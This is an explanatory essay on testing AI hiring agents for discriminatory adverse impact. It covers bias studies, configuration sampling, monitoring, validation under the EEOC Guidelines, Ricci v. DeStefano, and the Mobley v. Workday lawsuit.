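A test that measures only the quality of an agent's summaries can also miss disparities in the hiring decisions based on them. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo and colleagues had five small models summarize 250 made-up resumes for a social work job, each under White, Black, Asian and Hispanic names. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much a summary overlaps with a reference text, and the scores differed by no more than 0.02 between groups. Another language model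 then played a hiring manager who saw only the summaries. It selected White applicants at a rate 5% higher than Black or Hispanic applicants when the summaries came from Llama-2-7B, but the largest gap was under 2% when they came from Gemma-2-2B.

In another experiment, the same researchers tried to provoke offensive answers from chatbots. The smaller of two Gemma-2 models did worse when the provocation came on its own, but the larger one did worse when the provocation followed an ordinary conversation. Although this wasn't a hiring test, it is a reason to use whole conversations when testing an agent that chats with applicants.

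Hiring agents also make many small choices that a tester might not think to check, such as whether to text or email someone. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for bias in everyday decisions like these. They gave agents personas that differed in race, gender identity or political ideology, and had them choose between two reasonable actions. The groups' choices differed significantly in 506 situations. For example, agents with Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels, such as an online portal instead of a text message, 40% of the time, compared with 57% for agents with White, Black and Asian personas.

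The number 506 doesn't measure how common such bias is, because the researchers rewrote and reran scenarios that showed no difference. The agents also played members of each group rather than judging applicants. The method could still help an employer find its agent's worst configurations.

### Can anyone certify a general-purpose model as fair?

This evidence makes it doubtful that a vendor could test a model just once and have the result hold for every employer. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that nobody can make a general-purpose language model fair across all its uses, even with perfect measurements.

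Measures of group fairness compare groups within a particular population. The developer of a model for one court district can adjust it to the people there, but a language model serves many populations. Theoretical work has found that no nontrivial model can treat groups fairly in every population it might be used on.

A lender may want a model to ignore sex, but the same model needs to take sex into account when it answers a medical question or edits an email about a dispute between a man and a woman. Removing information about sex to suit the lender makes the model worse at those other tasks.

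Job requirements that have no adverse impact separately can have one when combined. Most agents pass the output of one step to the next, so certifying each step separately would not show that the whole agent is free of adverse impact.

This is a good argument against any vendor who advertises an "unbiased" model. It is much weaker against testing a bounded deployment, in which one employer uses an agent for specified jobs under specified instructions. That employer knows roughly who applies, what the agent decides and which groups the law protects, and can test all the steps together. Disparate impact claims under Title VII likewise concern particular employment practices, not whether the underlying model is fair in general. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluation in specific contexts and acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically.

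However, a deployment limits an agent's uses only if something enforces the limits. If managers can type anything into a text box, the agent still has an unlimited number of uses, even within one company.

### Limiting what managers can change

The employer should first list everything that can differ between two uses of the agent: the model version, the vendor's built-in instructions, the manager's instructions, the job posting, the company text, the cutoff, the decision format, and the tools and data the agent can reach. Even with 10 types of job, six criteria that a manager can switch on or off, three cutoffs and two decision formats, there are 10 × 64 × 3 × 2 = 3,840 configurations, not counting differences in free text.

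The next step is to remove variation that the business doesn't need. An employer could fix the model version, company text, cutoff and decision format, and replace the text box with four approved sets of criteria for each type of job. That leaves 40 configurations. HireVue's customers already choose from a menu of tested competencies. Zollo and colleagues suggest that researchers develop "safe" presets for AI systems, along with tools that flag risky settings.

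Managers lose some of the flexibility that is a large part of why companies buy agents. They may also get around the arrangement by putting their preferences in the job posting, which the agent reads too. The employer therefore has to control the wording of postings or test each new one. Kitahara and Yamaguchi propose checking each posting for words that have triggered bias, testing it on a balanced set of candidate profiles, and sending it for revision or human review if any group's impact ratio falls below 0.80.

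Free text is less risky if the agent uses it only to draft interview questions for people who have already passed screening. If a manager wants a new criterion for screening, the employer can test it and add it to the menu.

### Choosing which configurations to test

Suppose the 40 configurations have equal numbers of applicants. In 36 of them the impact ratio for women is 1.0, and in the other four it is 0.6. The average is (36 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.6) / 40 = 0.96, so reporting only the average would hide the four low ratios.

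Testing a few configurations at random may not find the problem either. A sample of five misses all four bad configurations if they are all among the 35 that nobody tests. The probability of this is

(35/40) × (34/39) × (33/38) × (32/37) = 57%

With a sample of 20, the fractions start at 20/40, and the probability falls to about 5%.

A test can miss a bad configuration even when the sample includes it. Suppose the tester runs applications from 50 men and 50 women through each sampled configuration, and the bad ones advance 50% of men and 30% of women on average. A significance test would detect each bad configuration in the sample only about half the time, so testing a sample of 20 would miss all four about 29% of the time. With 200 men and 200 women, the test would detect each one in the sample about 98% of the time.

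If testing is cheap, the employer may as well test all 40. Forty matched-application tests of the size Morla and colleagues recommend would cost less than $80 with Haiku. A full agent would cost more to test.

Sampling is more useful when there are thousands of configurations. If 10% of them are bad, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. If 1% are bad, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. If a tester examines *n* randomly chosen configurations and correctly finds that none are bad, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/*n* of the whole set are bad. For 60 configurations, that limit is about 5%.

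This only holds for the set she sampled from. Last year's instructions are a poor guide if the company is about to hire for a different type of job.

The tester should also include configurations that seem risky, such as those that mention cultural fit or have a very high cutoff. She should report these results separately from those of the random sample, because combining the two would distort any estimate of how common bad configurations are. She should choose the sample and the measures before seeing any results. Otherwise, an employer could keep adjusting the test until the agent looked fair, which Zollo and colleagues call "d-hacking" (discrimination hacking).

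### Reporting the worst result as well as the average

A report on the 40 configurations should give the average ratio (0.96), the lowest ratio (0.6), and the share of configurations with a ratio below 0.80 (10%). It should also say how many people applied under those configurations, because a low ratio matters more for a job with 5,000 applicants than for one with 20.

Studies of hiring models often report averages. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) notes that the 2024 study of resume retrieval averaged its results over job descriptions, and reanalyzes the data using principles from risk science. A buyer can use an average over job descriptions to judge which model is generally better, but it doesn't show how the agent will treat an applicant for a particular job.

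The lowest ratio is partly due to bad luck. Suppose all 40 configurations advance half of the men and half of the women on average, and the tester runs each one on applications from 50 men and 50 women. The lowest of the 40 ratios for women would typically be around 0.65 through chance alone. The tester should rerun the worst configurations on a new set of applications and report the second result. If a ratio of 0.6 rises to 1.0 in the second test, the first result was probably noise.

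### When to test again

A new model is the clearest reason to retest. Gao and colleagues gave different models the same prompt and applications. GPT-3.5 favored White applicants, the later GPT-4o mini favored Black applicants by 0.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 mini had no significant gap. A yearly audit could come too late to catch such a change.

New instructions, new types of job, and changes to the company text, cutoff, decision format or tools should also trigger a test. A full test after every small edit would be excessive. To decide which edits need one, the employer can keep a fixed set of a few hundred applications and run them through the old and new versions of the agent. If repeated runs of the old version differ on 6% of decisions, and the old and new versions differ on 7%, the edit has probably changed little. If the two versions differ on 20%, the new one needs a full test.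 The employer should make this comparison separately for each group, because an edit that changes few decisions overall could still affect mostly women.

The employer can detect unannounced changes by running the same set of applications every week. If the decisions suddenly shift, the vendor may have updated the model.

### Monitoring between tests

Live data can reveal problems that no test anticipated, such as a change in who applies. The employer can get the quickest warning from the overall share of applicants the agent advances, which it can calculate the same day without knowing anyone's race or sex. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's text, Mistral's acceptance rate fell by more than half. A drop like that shows that the agent is applying a different standard and that the earlier test may no longer apply, though it doesn't prove bias.

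The employer should also track selection rates by group for each configuration, using running totals for configurations with few applicants. Frequent checks produce false alarms. An employer that tests each week's new applicants separately at the usual 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the agent treats everyone equally. Requiring a gap of three standard errors instead of about two reduces that chance to 13%, but small real gaps then take longer to detect.

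An employer that still allows free-text instructions can monitor the results, but it will usually learn that an instruction was harmful only after the agent has used it to reject people. A vacancy with 40 applicants may close before there is enough data to detect adverse impact.

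## What to do when the test shows adverse impact

An employer that measures an impact ratio of 0.67 and gets about the same result from a second set of applications has not necessarily broken the law, because it may be able to justify the procedure. Under the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the employer's two main options are to change the procedure to remove the adverse impact or to keep the procedure and validate it.

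The EEOC is withdrawing the Guidelines, and the Justice Department would accept much weaker proof from employers. But as National Law Review explains, the business necessity defense comes from the statute, so an employer defending an agent in court will probably still need validation evidence.

### Three kinds of validation

Validation normally starts with a job analysis, which identifies what people in the job do and which parts of the work matter most. A manager's chat with an agent about her ideal candidate could contribute to a job analysis, but it isn't one.

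A criterion-related study tests whether people who score higher do the job better. A retail chain could save the agent's scores for everyone it hires as a salesperson, wait a year, and compare the scores with each person's sales. Under the Guidelines, the correlation should generally be significant at the 5% level. If the chain uses supervisors' ratings instead of sales, the supervisors must not see the agent's scores, because the scores could influence their ratings.

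This takes more employees than most vacancies provide. If the true correlation is 0.30, the chain needs about 85 salespeople for an 80% chance of a significant result. The chain can also observe performance only for the people it hired, and if it hired mostly high scorers, their scores will be bunched together. If their scores vary half as much as all applicants' scores, the correlation shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.16, and the chain needs about 320 salespeople. It can combine data from its stores if the work is substantially the same, but this helps only if the stores also use the same configuration.

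A quicker version runs the agent on the applications that current employees originally submitted, not their current resumes, which already list the job. This takes an afternoon, so the chain can easily try many sets of instructions and be misled by the best result. If it tries 40 sets on 100 employees, the best one will typically show a correlation of about 0.2, which looks significant, even if all 40 are useless and unrelated to each other. The Guidelines warn against this kind of overstatement and suggest cross-validation, which here means checking the best instructions on different employees.

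The same data can show whether the agent underrates a group. If women who scored 70 sell as much as men who scored 80, the gap in scores doesn't reflect a gap in performance. Under the Guidelines, this is unfairness, and employers with enough data should look for it.

A content study shows that a procedure samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. An agent that reads resumes never sees anyone work, but the Guidelines also accept requirements for past experience if the tasks closely resemble those in the job. The chain could therefore use a content study to justify requiring two years of furniture sales experience for a job selling furniture. It couldn't use one to justify screening for traits such as leadership, judgment and personality, because a content study can't support inferences about mental processes. It also couldn't justify requiring familiarity with its own checkout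 software, which new employees would learn at work. Content validity is therefore the most practical approach for an agent with concrete criteria, but it can't justify an instruction to find people who will "fit a fast-moving team".

A content study supports the criterion as written, but the employer also needs evidence that the agent applies it that way. The employer could have two trained people check a few hundred resumes against the criterion, then compare their answers with the agent's.

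A construct study is for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as adaptability. The employer has to show that the agent's adaptability rating measures adaptability, and that adaptable people do the job better. Showing the second generally also requires a criterion-related study, and the EEOC calls the whole effort "extensive and arduous". An employer with enough data for this could more easily run a criterion-related study on the agent's overall score.

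Evidence that supports a pass mark may not support a ranking. A job analysis might show that salespeople need two years of experience without showing that eight years are better than four. If an agent's ranking has more adverse impact than a simple pass mark would, the employer needs evidence for the ranking itself.

Employers can't rely on a vendor's marketing, reputation or customer testimonials as evidence of validity. They can use a vendor's criterion-related study, but only if the employees in the study did substantially the same major work as the employer's own employees in the job, and no other difference between the two settings is likely to change the result much.

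### Can a language model pick the better applicant?

Recent research has mostly tested a narrower question than job performance. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 186 job descriptions and had language models write resumes that met exactly the required qualifications. The researchers deleted some required qualifications to make weaker versions and added some preferred ones to make stronger versions, so they knew the right answer for each pair. They then asked nine models to compare the resumes and allowed them to abstain.

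Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs, but models often scored below 95%. Larger and newer models did better. Models did worse when the two resumes were similar, as they are near a cutoff. They also did not reliably abstain when two candidates had the same qualifications but different signals of race or sex. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models favored Black candidates and women.

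Castleman and colleagues call their main measure "criterion validity", but it differs from the criterion-related validity in the Guidelines because the candidates were invented and never did the job. The measure shows whether a model recognizes the listed qualifications, not whether those qualifications predict job performance. An employer could use the same method on its own job postings to support a content validity study.

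A model can also rank candidates by competence fairly well and still change its decisions because of irrelevant differences in presentation. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.781 for ranking candidates correctly, and Mistral 7B scored 0.644. Two keyword-matching methods were less accurate than either model, but they changed only 4% and 5% of their decisions when the presentation changed, far fewer than the language models did. If members of different groups tend to describe the same experience differently, this sensitivity could cause adverse impact that no job analysis would justify.

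### When the instructions or the model change

According to the Guidelines, employers should administer and score a procedure under standardized conditions. The Guidelines set no expiry date for validity studies. Whether a study is outdated depends on all the circumstances, including changes in the job and the labor market.

The rule on borrowed studies is probably the best guide for agents. An employer can't rely on someone else's study if the two situations differ in ways likely to affect validity significantly. New instructions create such a difference if they change what the agent looks for. A study of an agent that looked for sales experience doesn't support using the same agent after a manager tells it to prefer startup experience.

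If the employer replaces the model but keeps the instructions, some of the evidence still applies. A content study still supports the criteria, because the criteria and the job haven't changed, but the employer has to check again that the agent applies them correctly. For a criterion-related study, the chain can run the new model on the saved applications of employees whose sales it already knows. A company that replaces a written exam can't do this, because nobody has taken the new one. But the old model helped choose those employees, so the data provide little evidence about applicants whom only the new model would have advanced.

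Random variation between runs also makes an agent worse at predicting performance. Suppose a score with no random variation would correlate with sales at 0.40, and two runs of the agent on the same applications correlate with each other at 0.50. A single run's correlation with sales is then 0.40 × √0.50, or 0.28. Averaging five runs raises it to about 0.37. An employer should therefore validate the agent using the same number of runs per applicant as it uses in hiring. A study based on five-run averages would overstate the validity of an agent that reads each resume once.

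### Do the agent's stated reasons count as evidence?

An agent's written reasons are weak evidence of the criteria it used. Roy and colleagues found that models' explanations can differ from the factors that change their decisions, as did Karvonen and Marks. The Guidelines also reject "nonempirical or anecdotal accounts" as a substitute for evidence of validity, and an agent's explanation of its own decision seems to fit that description.

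The employer can test the agent's stated reason for rejecting an applicant. If the reason was that she had no retail experience, the employer adds a retail job to her resume and runs each version 20 times. If the agent advances the original twice and the edited version 15 times, retail experience probably mattered. If it advances each version twice, something else was enough to reject her.

Stated reasons can still matter in a lawsuit. A plaintiff could present "not a culture fit" as the employer's own record of a criterion it never validated.

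### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Under the Guidelines, an employer with two procedures that are substantially equally valid should use the one with less adverse impact. As part of a validity study, the employer should look for such alternatives, including other ways of using the same procedure, such as a pass mark instead of a ranking.

Rewriting or deleting a criterion is usually the easiest change to make to an agent. Removing a stage can also help. In the earlier example with an impact ratio of 0.90 at each of three stages, the ratio for the whole process was 0.73. Without the chat stage it would be 0.81, if the other two stages worked as before.

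Another option is structured scoring, in which the agent rates applicants on each criterion, using a written definition, before anyone ranks them. The EEOC suggests converting an unscored procedure that has adverse impact into a scored one and then validating it. Scoring doesn't necessarily reduce the gap, but it makes the criterion responsible easier to find. The employer can also try another model, or replace the agent's screening with a narrower tool, such as a work-sample test, and leave the agent to schedule interviews.

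This invented example shows how an employer might compare the options. Each version advances 500 of the same 2,000 applicants. The last column comes from running each version on the original applications of 300 current salespeople.

| Version | Men advanced, of 1,000 | Women advanced, of 1,000 | Impact ratio | Correlation with sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current agent | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
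| No credit for an unbroken work history | 265 | 235 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Different model | 280 | 220 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Availability for shifts only | 255 | 245 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

The chain should stop giving credit for an unbroken work history, because doing so greatly narrows the gap and barely weakens prediction. It also has a reasonable case for refusing to screen on availability alone, though the case is not conclusive, because with 300 employees each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.11.

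Comparisons like this are cheap. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of scoring 1,000 applications with OpenAI's GPT-4o at about $10.50, so rescoring 2,000 applications would cost about $21.

Employers may have a greater legal duty to look for alternatives because changes to an agent's instructions are easy to test. The Guidelines let an employer keep using a validated procedure if it has made "a reasonable effort to become aware of" alternatives. An employer that never tried deleting a sentence from its agent's instructions could hardly claim to have made that effort.

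It also helps plaintiffs, who must show that the employer refused to adopt an available alternative. If the employer has saved its applications and configuration, a plaintiff's expert can obtain them during the lawsuit and produce a table like the one above. The expert would still need evidence that the alternative works equally well, and both sides should confirm the result on new applications.

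### Eightfold's comparison

Anzenberg and colleagues provide some evidence for a narrower tool. They compared Match Score, a model trained on hiring data, with nine general-purpose language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. All four researchers work at Eightfold, the hiring software company that makes Match Score.

They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For fairness, they compared how often each group reached the upper part of the scores, using the median as the cutoff. These are the results for Match Score and four of the language models:

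| Model | AUC | Lowest impact ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and sex combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

The paper's abstract compares Match Score with the best language model on each measure. Match Score scored 0.85 against 0.77 for accuracy (AUC) and 0.957 against 0.809 for race. No single language model achieved both 0.77 and 0.809, so an employer choosing among the language models would have had to accept either a lower AUC or a larger racial gap.

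The resumes given to the models had no names or contact details, and the prompt for the language models included an instruction not to judge anyone by race or gender. The gaps therefore probably came from the rest of the resume, and a matched-application test that varies the names would not reveal them. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias within the language models, but the study didn't hold qualifications constant, so some of the difference could reflect who applied for which jobs. The smallest groups also affect the results. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 compares Native American candidates with Asian candidates, while its ratio for Black candidates was 0.860.

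The accuracy figures are of limited use for validation because the AUC measures agreement with employers' past choices, not job performance. Candidates counted as "successful" if they got an on-site interview, an offer or the job. Match Score has an advantage at predicting these decisions because it was trained on hiring data. The advantage would be larger if recruiters saw Match Scores when choosing whom to interview, as customers of such a product normally would.

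A plaintiff could cite this study to show that a specialized model can have less adverse impact than a general-purpose one. To show that the specialized model would serve a particular employer equally well, she would need evidence about performance in that employer's jobs. The language models in the study are now old, so an employer would have to repeat the comparison with current ones.

### The limit set by Ricci v. DeStefano

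An employer can discriminate by the way it responds to a bad result. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. The pass rate on the captain exam was 64% for white candidates and 37.5% for both Black and Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant exam, it was 58.1% for white, 31.6% for Black and 20% for Hispanic candidates. The impact ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.59. No Black candidate ranked high enough to be considered for the positions then open.

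After the city discarded the results, 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed the test sued. The Supreme Court (2009) ruled for them in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. It held that the city had acted because of race, and that wanting to avoid disparate impact liability did not by itself excuse this. An employer that takes a race-conscious step to avoid that liability needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

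Low impact ratios alone don't meet that standard. The employer also needs strong evidence that the procedure isn't job related, or that it has an equally valid alternative with less impact. New Haven lacked strong evidence of either. The test developer had based the exams on detailed analyses of both jobs and was ready to supply a technical report on their validity, but the city never asked for it. The city's evidence of an alternative came partly from a competing consultant who hadn't studied the exams in detail. An employer that has validated its agent and compared alternatives would be much better able to judge whether it has a strong basis.

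The majority distinguished this from the design stage. Before using a procedure, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Under this distinction, it seems permissible for a chain to test two sets of neutral criteria on old applications, choose the equally job-related set that excludes fewer women, and apply it to everyone in the next vacancy.

Changing an existing shortlist is much riskier. If an agent has picked 15 men and 5 women, and the employer reruns it with different instructions until the list contains 10 of each, the men who lost their places could sue, as the firefighters in *Ricci* did. *Ricci* concerned race, but according to the Office of Legal Counsel, a federal appeals court has extended its logic to sex. The employer could point out that the firefighters had studied for months for a known exam, while applicants rarely know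 an agent's criteria. But the Court started from the principle that making an employment decision because of race is disparate treatment unless the employer has a valid defense, and that principle applies whether or not the applicants studied.

An employer may have a reason to rerun the agent that is unrelated to the test result. For example, if the agent misread dates and recorded employment gaps that didn't exist, the employer can correct the error for every applicant, regardless of which group benefits.

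The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel says that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. That is stricter than the *Ricci* majority's discussion of test design suggests. According to Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders reply that the *Ricci* majority already resolved the supposed conflict between the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact. The majority opinion is the controlling precedent, but the Office's opinion binds the EEOC. An employer that drops a criterion should therefore record the evidence that the criterion didn't predict performance, as well as the change in the impact ratio.

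### Telling an agent to balance a shortlist

If a manager instructs an agent to "make sure the shortlist is balanced by race and sex", the agent can comply only by working out each applicant's race and sex and advancing some people over others for that reason. This is disparate treatment of the people it passes over, even if the manager wrote the instruction as part of the agent's design, before anyone applied. By contrast, deleting the credit for an unbroken work history changes the rule for everyone and doesn't require the agent to know which applicants are women.

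Title VII separately prohibits adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race or sex. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court relied on this rule to reject banding, which would have rounded exam scores so that candidates with similar scores counted as tied. Adopting banding after seeing the results, to make minority candidates' scores appear higher, would have been unlawful. Having an agent add five points to women's scores would violate the same rule if a court regards the agent's scores as test scores. Even if a court doesn't, the general ban on disparate treatment would apply.

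Giving the agent a vaguer instruction, such as "give some weight to diversity", is no safer. The employer is still asking the agent to consider group membership, and can't easily tell how much weight the agent gave it. Telling an agent to ignore race and sex is not balancing, but it doesn't work reliably.

The law is less clear on instructions about where to search. The *Ricci* majority did not question efforts to ensure that all groups have a fair opportunity to apply. Telling an agent to add a women's engineering association to its existing sources is probably outreach of this kind. But an employer that tells the agent to contact only the women it finds, and to skip equally qualified men, is selecting by sex.

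Employers now have less support for defending balancing as voluntary affirmative action. On June 29, 2026, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on them as a defense. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the rescission doesn't overturn *United Steelworkers v. Weber* or the later *Johnson* decision. In those cases, the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary plans under limited conditions. A line that a manager types into an agent's instructions is unlikely to meet those conditions.

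## What lawsuits have decided so far

No US court appears to have judged an adverse impact analysis of an AI hiring tool on its merits. *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in federal court in San Francisco in 2023, is the case most likely to produce such a ruling. Workday's tools mostly match applications to job postings, so they are less flexible than a hiring agent. But the rulings so far address questions that a lawsuit over an agent would also raise, such as whether a vendor can be liable and whether applicants to different employers can sue together.

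### When a software vendor can be liable

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, rather than the employers who use its recruiting platform, for discrimination by race, age and disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied.

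Federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent of" an employer, meaning a person or company that acts on the employer's behalf. The alleged agent is therefore the company Workday, regardless of whether its software is an AI agent or something simpler.

Workday argued that these laws don't cover software vendors. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She found that a company can be liable as an employer's legal agent if the employer delegates a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. At this stage, Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. He alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and didn't just apply employers' criteria "in a rote way". Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias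 Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC supported Mobley at the time and cited guidance that the agency later deleted.

Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not a legal agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges but sells it without telling customers. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the employer didn't know, nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

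A vendor whose agent drafts criteria and rejects applicants looks much more like Workday than like a spreadsheet maker. The vendor has a better defense if the agent only checks resumes against the employer's own list and applies that list literally. Testing can help show whether it does. Suppose trained reviewers apply an employer's written criteria accurately and pass 50% of applicants under 40 and 40% of older applicants, a ratio of 0.80. If the agent uses the same criteria on the same applications and passes 50% and 30%, the ratio is 0.60. The extra gap comes from how the agent reads the criteria, so the vendor could hardly claim that the agent applies them by rote.

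Lin dismissed a separate claim that Workday is an employment agency. An employment agency finds workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. This claim might be stronger against a vendor like Workable, whose agent searches for people and invites them to a chat. Workday had also argued that Title VII doesn't allow disparate impact claims against employment agencies, but Lin didn't need to decide that.

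The judge also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the appeals court's precedents, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. She allowed him to ask to restore these claims if Workday's records revealed an intent to discriminate.

### A disparate impact claim without selection rates

Judge Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed although he had no selection rates for any group. At this stage, he only had to plausibly allege that a disparity existed and that an identified practice caused it. Lin compared his rejections to one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants like him. She also relied on the rejections sent at night and on his allegations about biased training data.

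This would be very weak statistical evidence. It includes no comparison with younger, White or non-disabled applicants, so nobody could calculate an impact ratio from it. The more than 100 rejections also all went to one man, so something else in his resume could have counted against him every time. But Lin was only deciding whether the case should continue.

### The June 2026 ruling

By 2026 other applicants had joined *Mobley v. Workday* and added claims under California's civil rights law. Some neither lived in California nor had applied for jobs there. In March, Judge Lin dismissed these claims because the complaint contained no facts tying those applicants to California, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiffs then added an allegation that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters.

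Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin allowed the revised California claims to proceed on June 22. Workday had also argued that it couldn't be liable under California law if the employer wasn't. On the law firm Duane Morris' podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the three lawyers explain that Lin rejected this argument because an employer's legal agent can be directly liable in California for its own discrimination. If other courts agree, a vendor based in California could face claims under that state's law from applicants across the country.

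Workday won on some smaller points. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck a theory that Workday was liable for its own hiring, because both went beyond the changes she had permitted to the complaint.

The June ruling also restored a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma. Her revised complaint alleges that the tools can infer illness from signs such as employment gaps and medical leave. Workday objected only that she wasn't allowed to add this theory, so the ruling doesn't show that the theory is right. Still, an employer whose agent favors an unbroken work history could face the same allegation, and it would not see that risk in impact ratios by race and sex.

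### Do differences between employers defeat a group claim?

The age claim is the only claim in the case with a certified group so far. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join. The group covers people who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and did not recommend them. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

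Workday said the applicants had too little in common. Its customers can turn the AI features on or off, and can use or ignore the results. A feature that learns from an employer's current staff could affect older applicants differently at each company. The applicants also varied in their qualifications and in how often employers rejected them.

Lin found that the plaintiffs had identified a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI recommendation system. Whether that system has a disparate impact on people over 40 is a single question for the whole group. She compared the case to a suit over promotions at Costco. Some regions in that case showed no sign of discrimination, but the court still accepted nationwide statistics because Costco set its promotion practices centrally. She also cited *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, in which the court distinguished a biased test given to every applicant from the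 separate judgments of many managers.

The judge's definition of the group already excludes anyone the software screened using only criteria the employer selected. Workday could later argue, with evidence, that its recommendations merely carry out employers' preferences or that the system doesn't work uniformly.

Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) criticizes the order for giving more weight to the plaintiff's claims about what the products do than to Workday's evidence, which consisted of one declaration, deposition excerpts and a few written answers. That description is fair, but the standard at this stage is close to plausibility, and the order's only immediate consequence is that other applicants receive a notice.

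More than 15,000 people joined the group suing Workday. In two court filings on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group and opposed the plaintiffs' request to bring race, sex, age and disability claims on behalf of nationwide classes, which it says would include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the dispute, citing both filings and a Reuters report. Lin will hear both matters on March 9, 2027. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) had reported in September that the class hearing would be in March.

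Workday can now cite more variation in how its tools were built and used. The lawsuit covers three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a resume with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit.

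Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence about the feature's effect, because most job applications end that way. Suppose employers with the feature advance 8% of younger applicants and 5% of older ones, while employers without it advance 6% of both. The ratio of the older applicants' advancement rate to the younger applicants' rate is about 0.63 with the feature and 1.00 without it. But 95% of older applicants would report rejection or silence from employers with the feature and 94% from employers without it, so their declarations would look almost identical. A useful comparison would need advancement rates by age, preferably at the same employers before and after they turned the feature on.

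A vendor would have a stronger argument if each employer had written its own instructions for the agent. Workday's customers adjust settings on products that Workday designed, whereas employers using an agent can write the criteria themselves. If older applicants did badly at some employers and well at others, there might be no overall disparity to prove, and even a large one might come from a few employers' instructions.

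Differences between employers' instructions wouldn't always defeat a group claim, though. If an agent favors recent graduates under dozens of differently worded instructions, the likely cause is the model or the vendor's built-in instructions. The plaintiffs could show this by running the same applications through the agent with many employers' instructions, but they would first need access to the agent and those instructions.

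A vendor that blames its customers' instructions might avoid a nationwide case, but it also gives applicants a reason to sue those employers. The employers would then have to defend the criteria they wrote, and applicants might use the vendor's brief as evidence against them.

### What is different about age claims

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and each applicant must opt in to join a collective action under it. A Title VII class action for damages normally includes everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out, but courts apply stricter requirements before certifying the class. Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join the Workday collective, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026) by Wiggins Childs, a law firm representing the plaintiffs.

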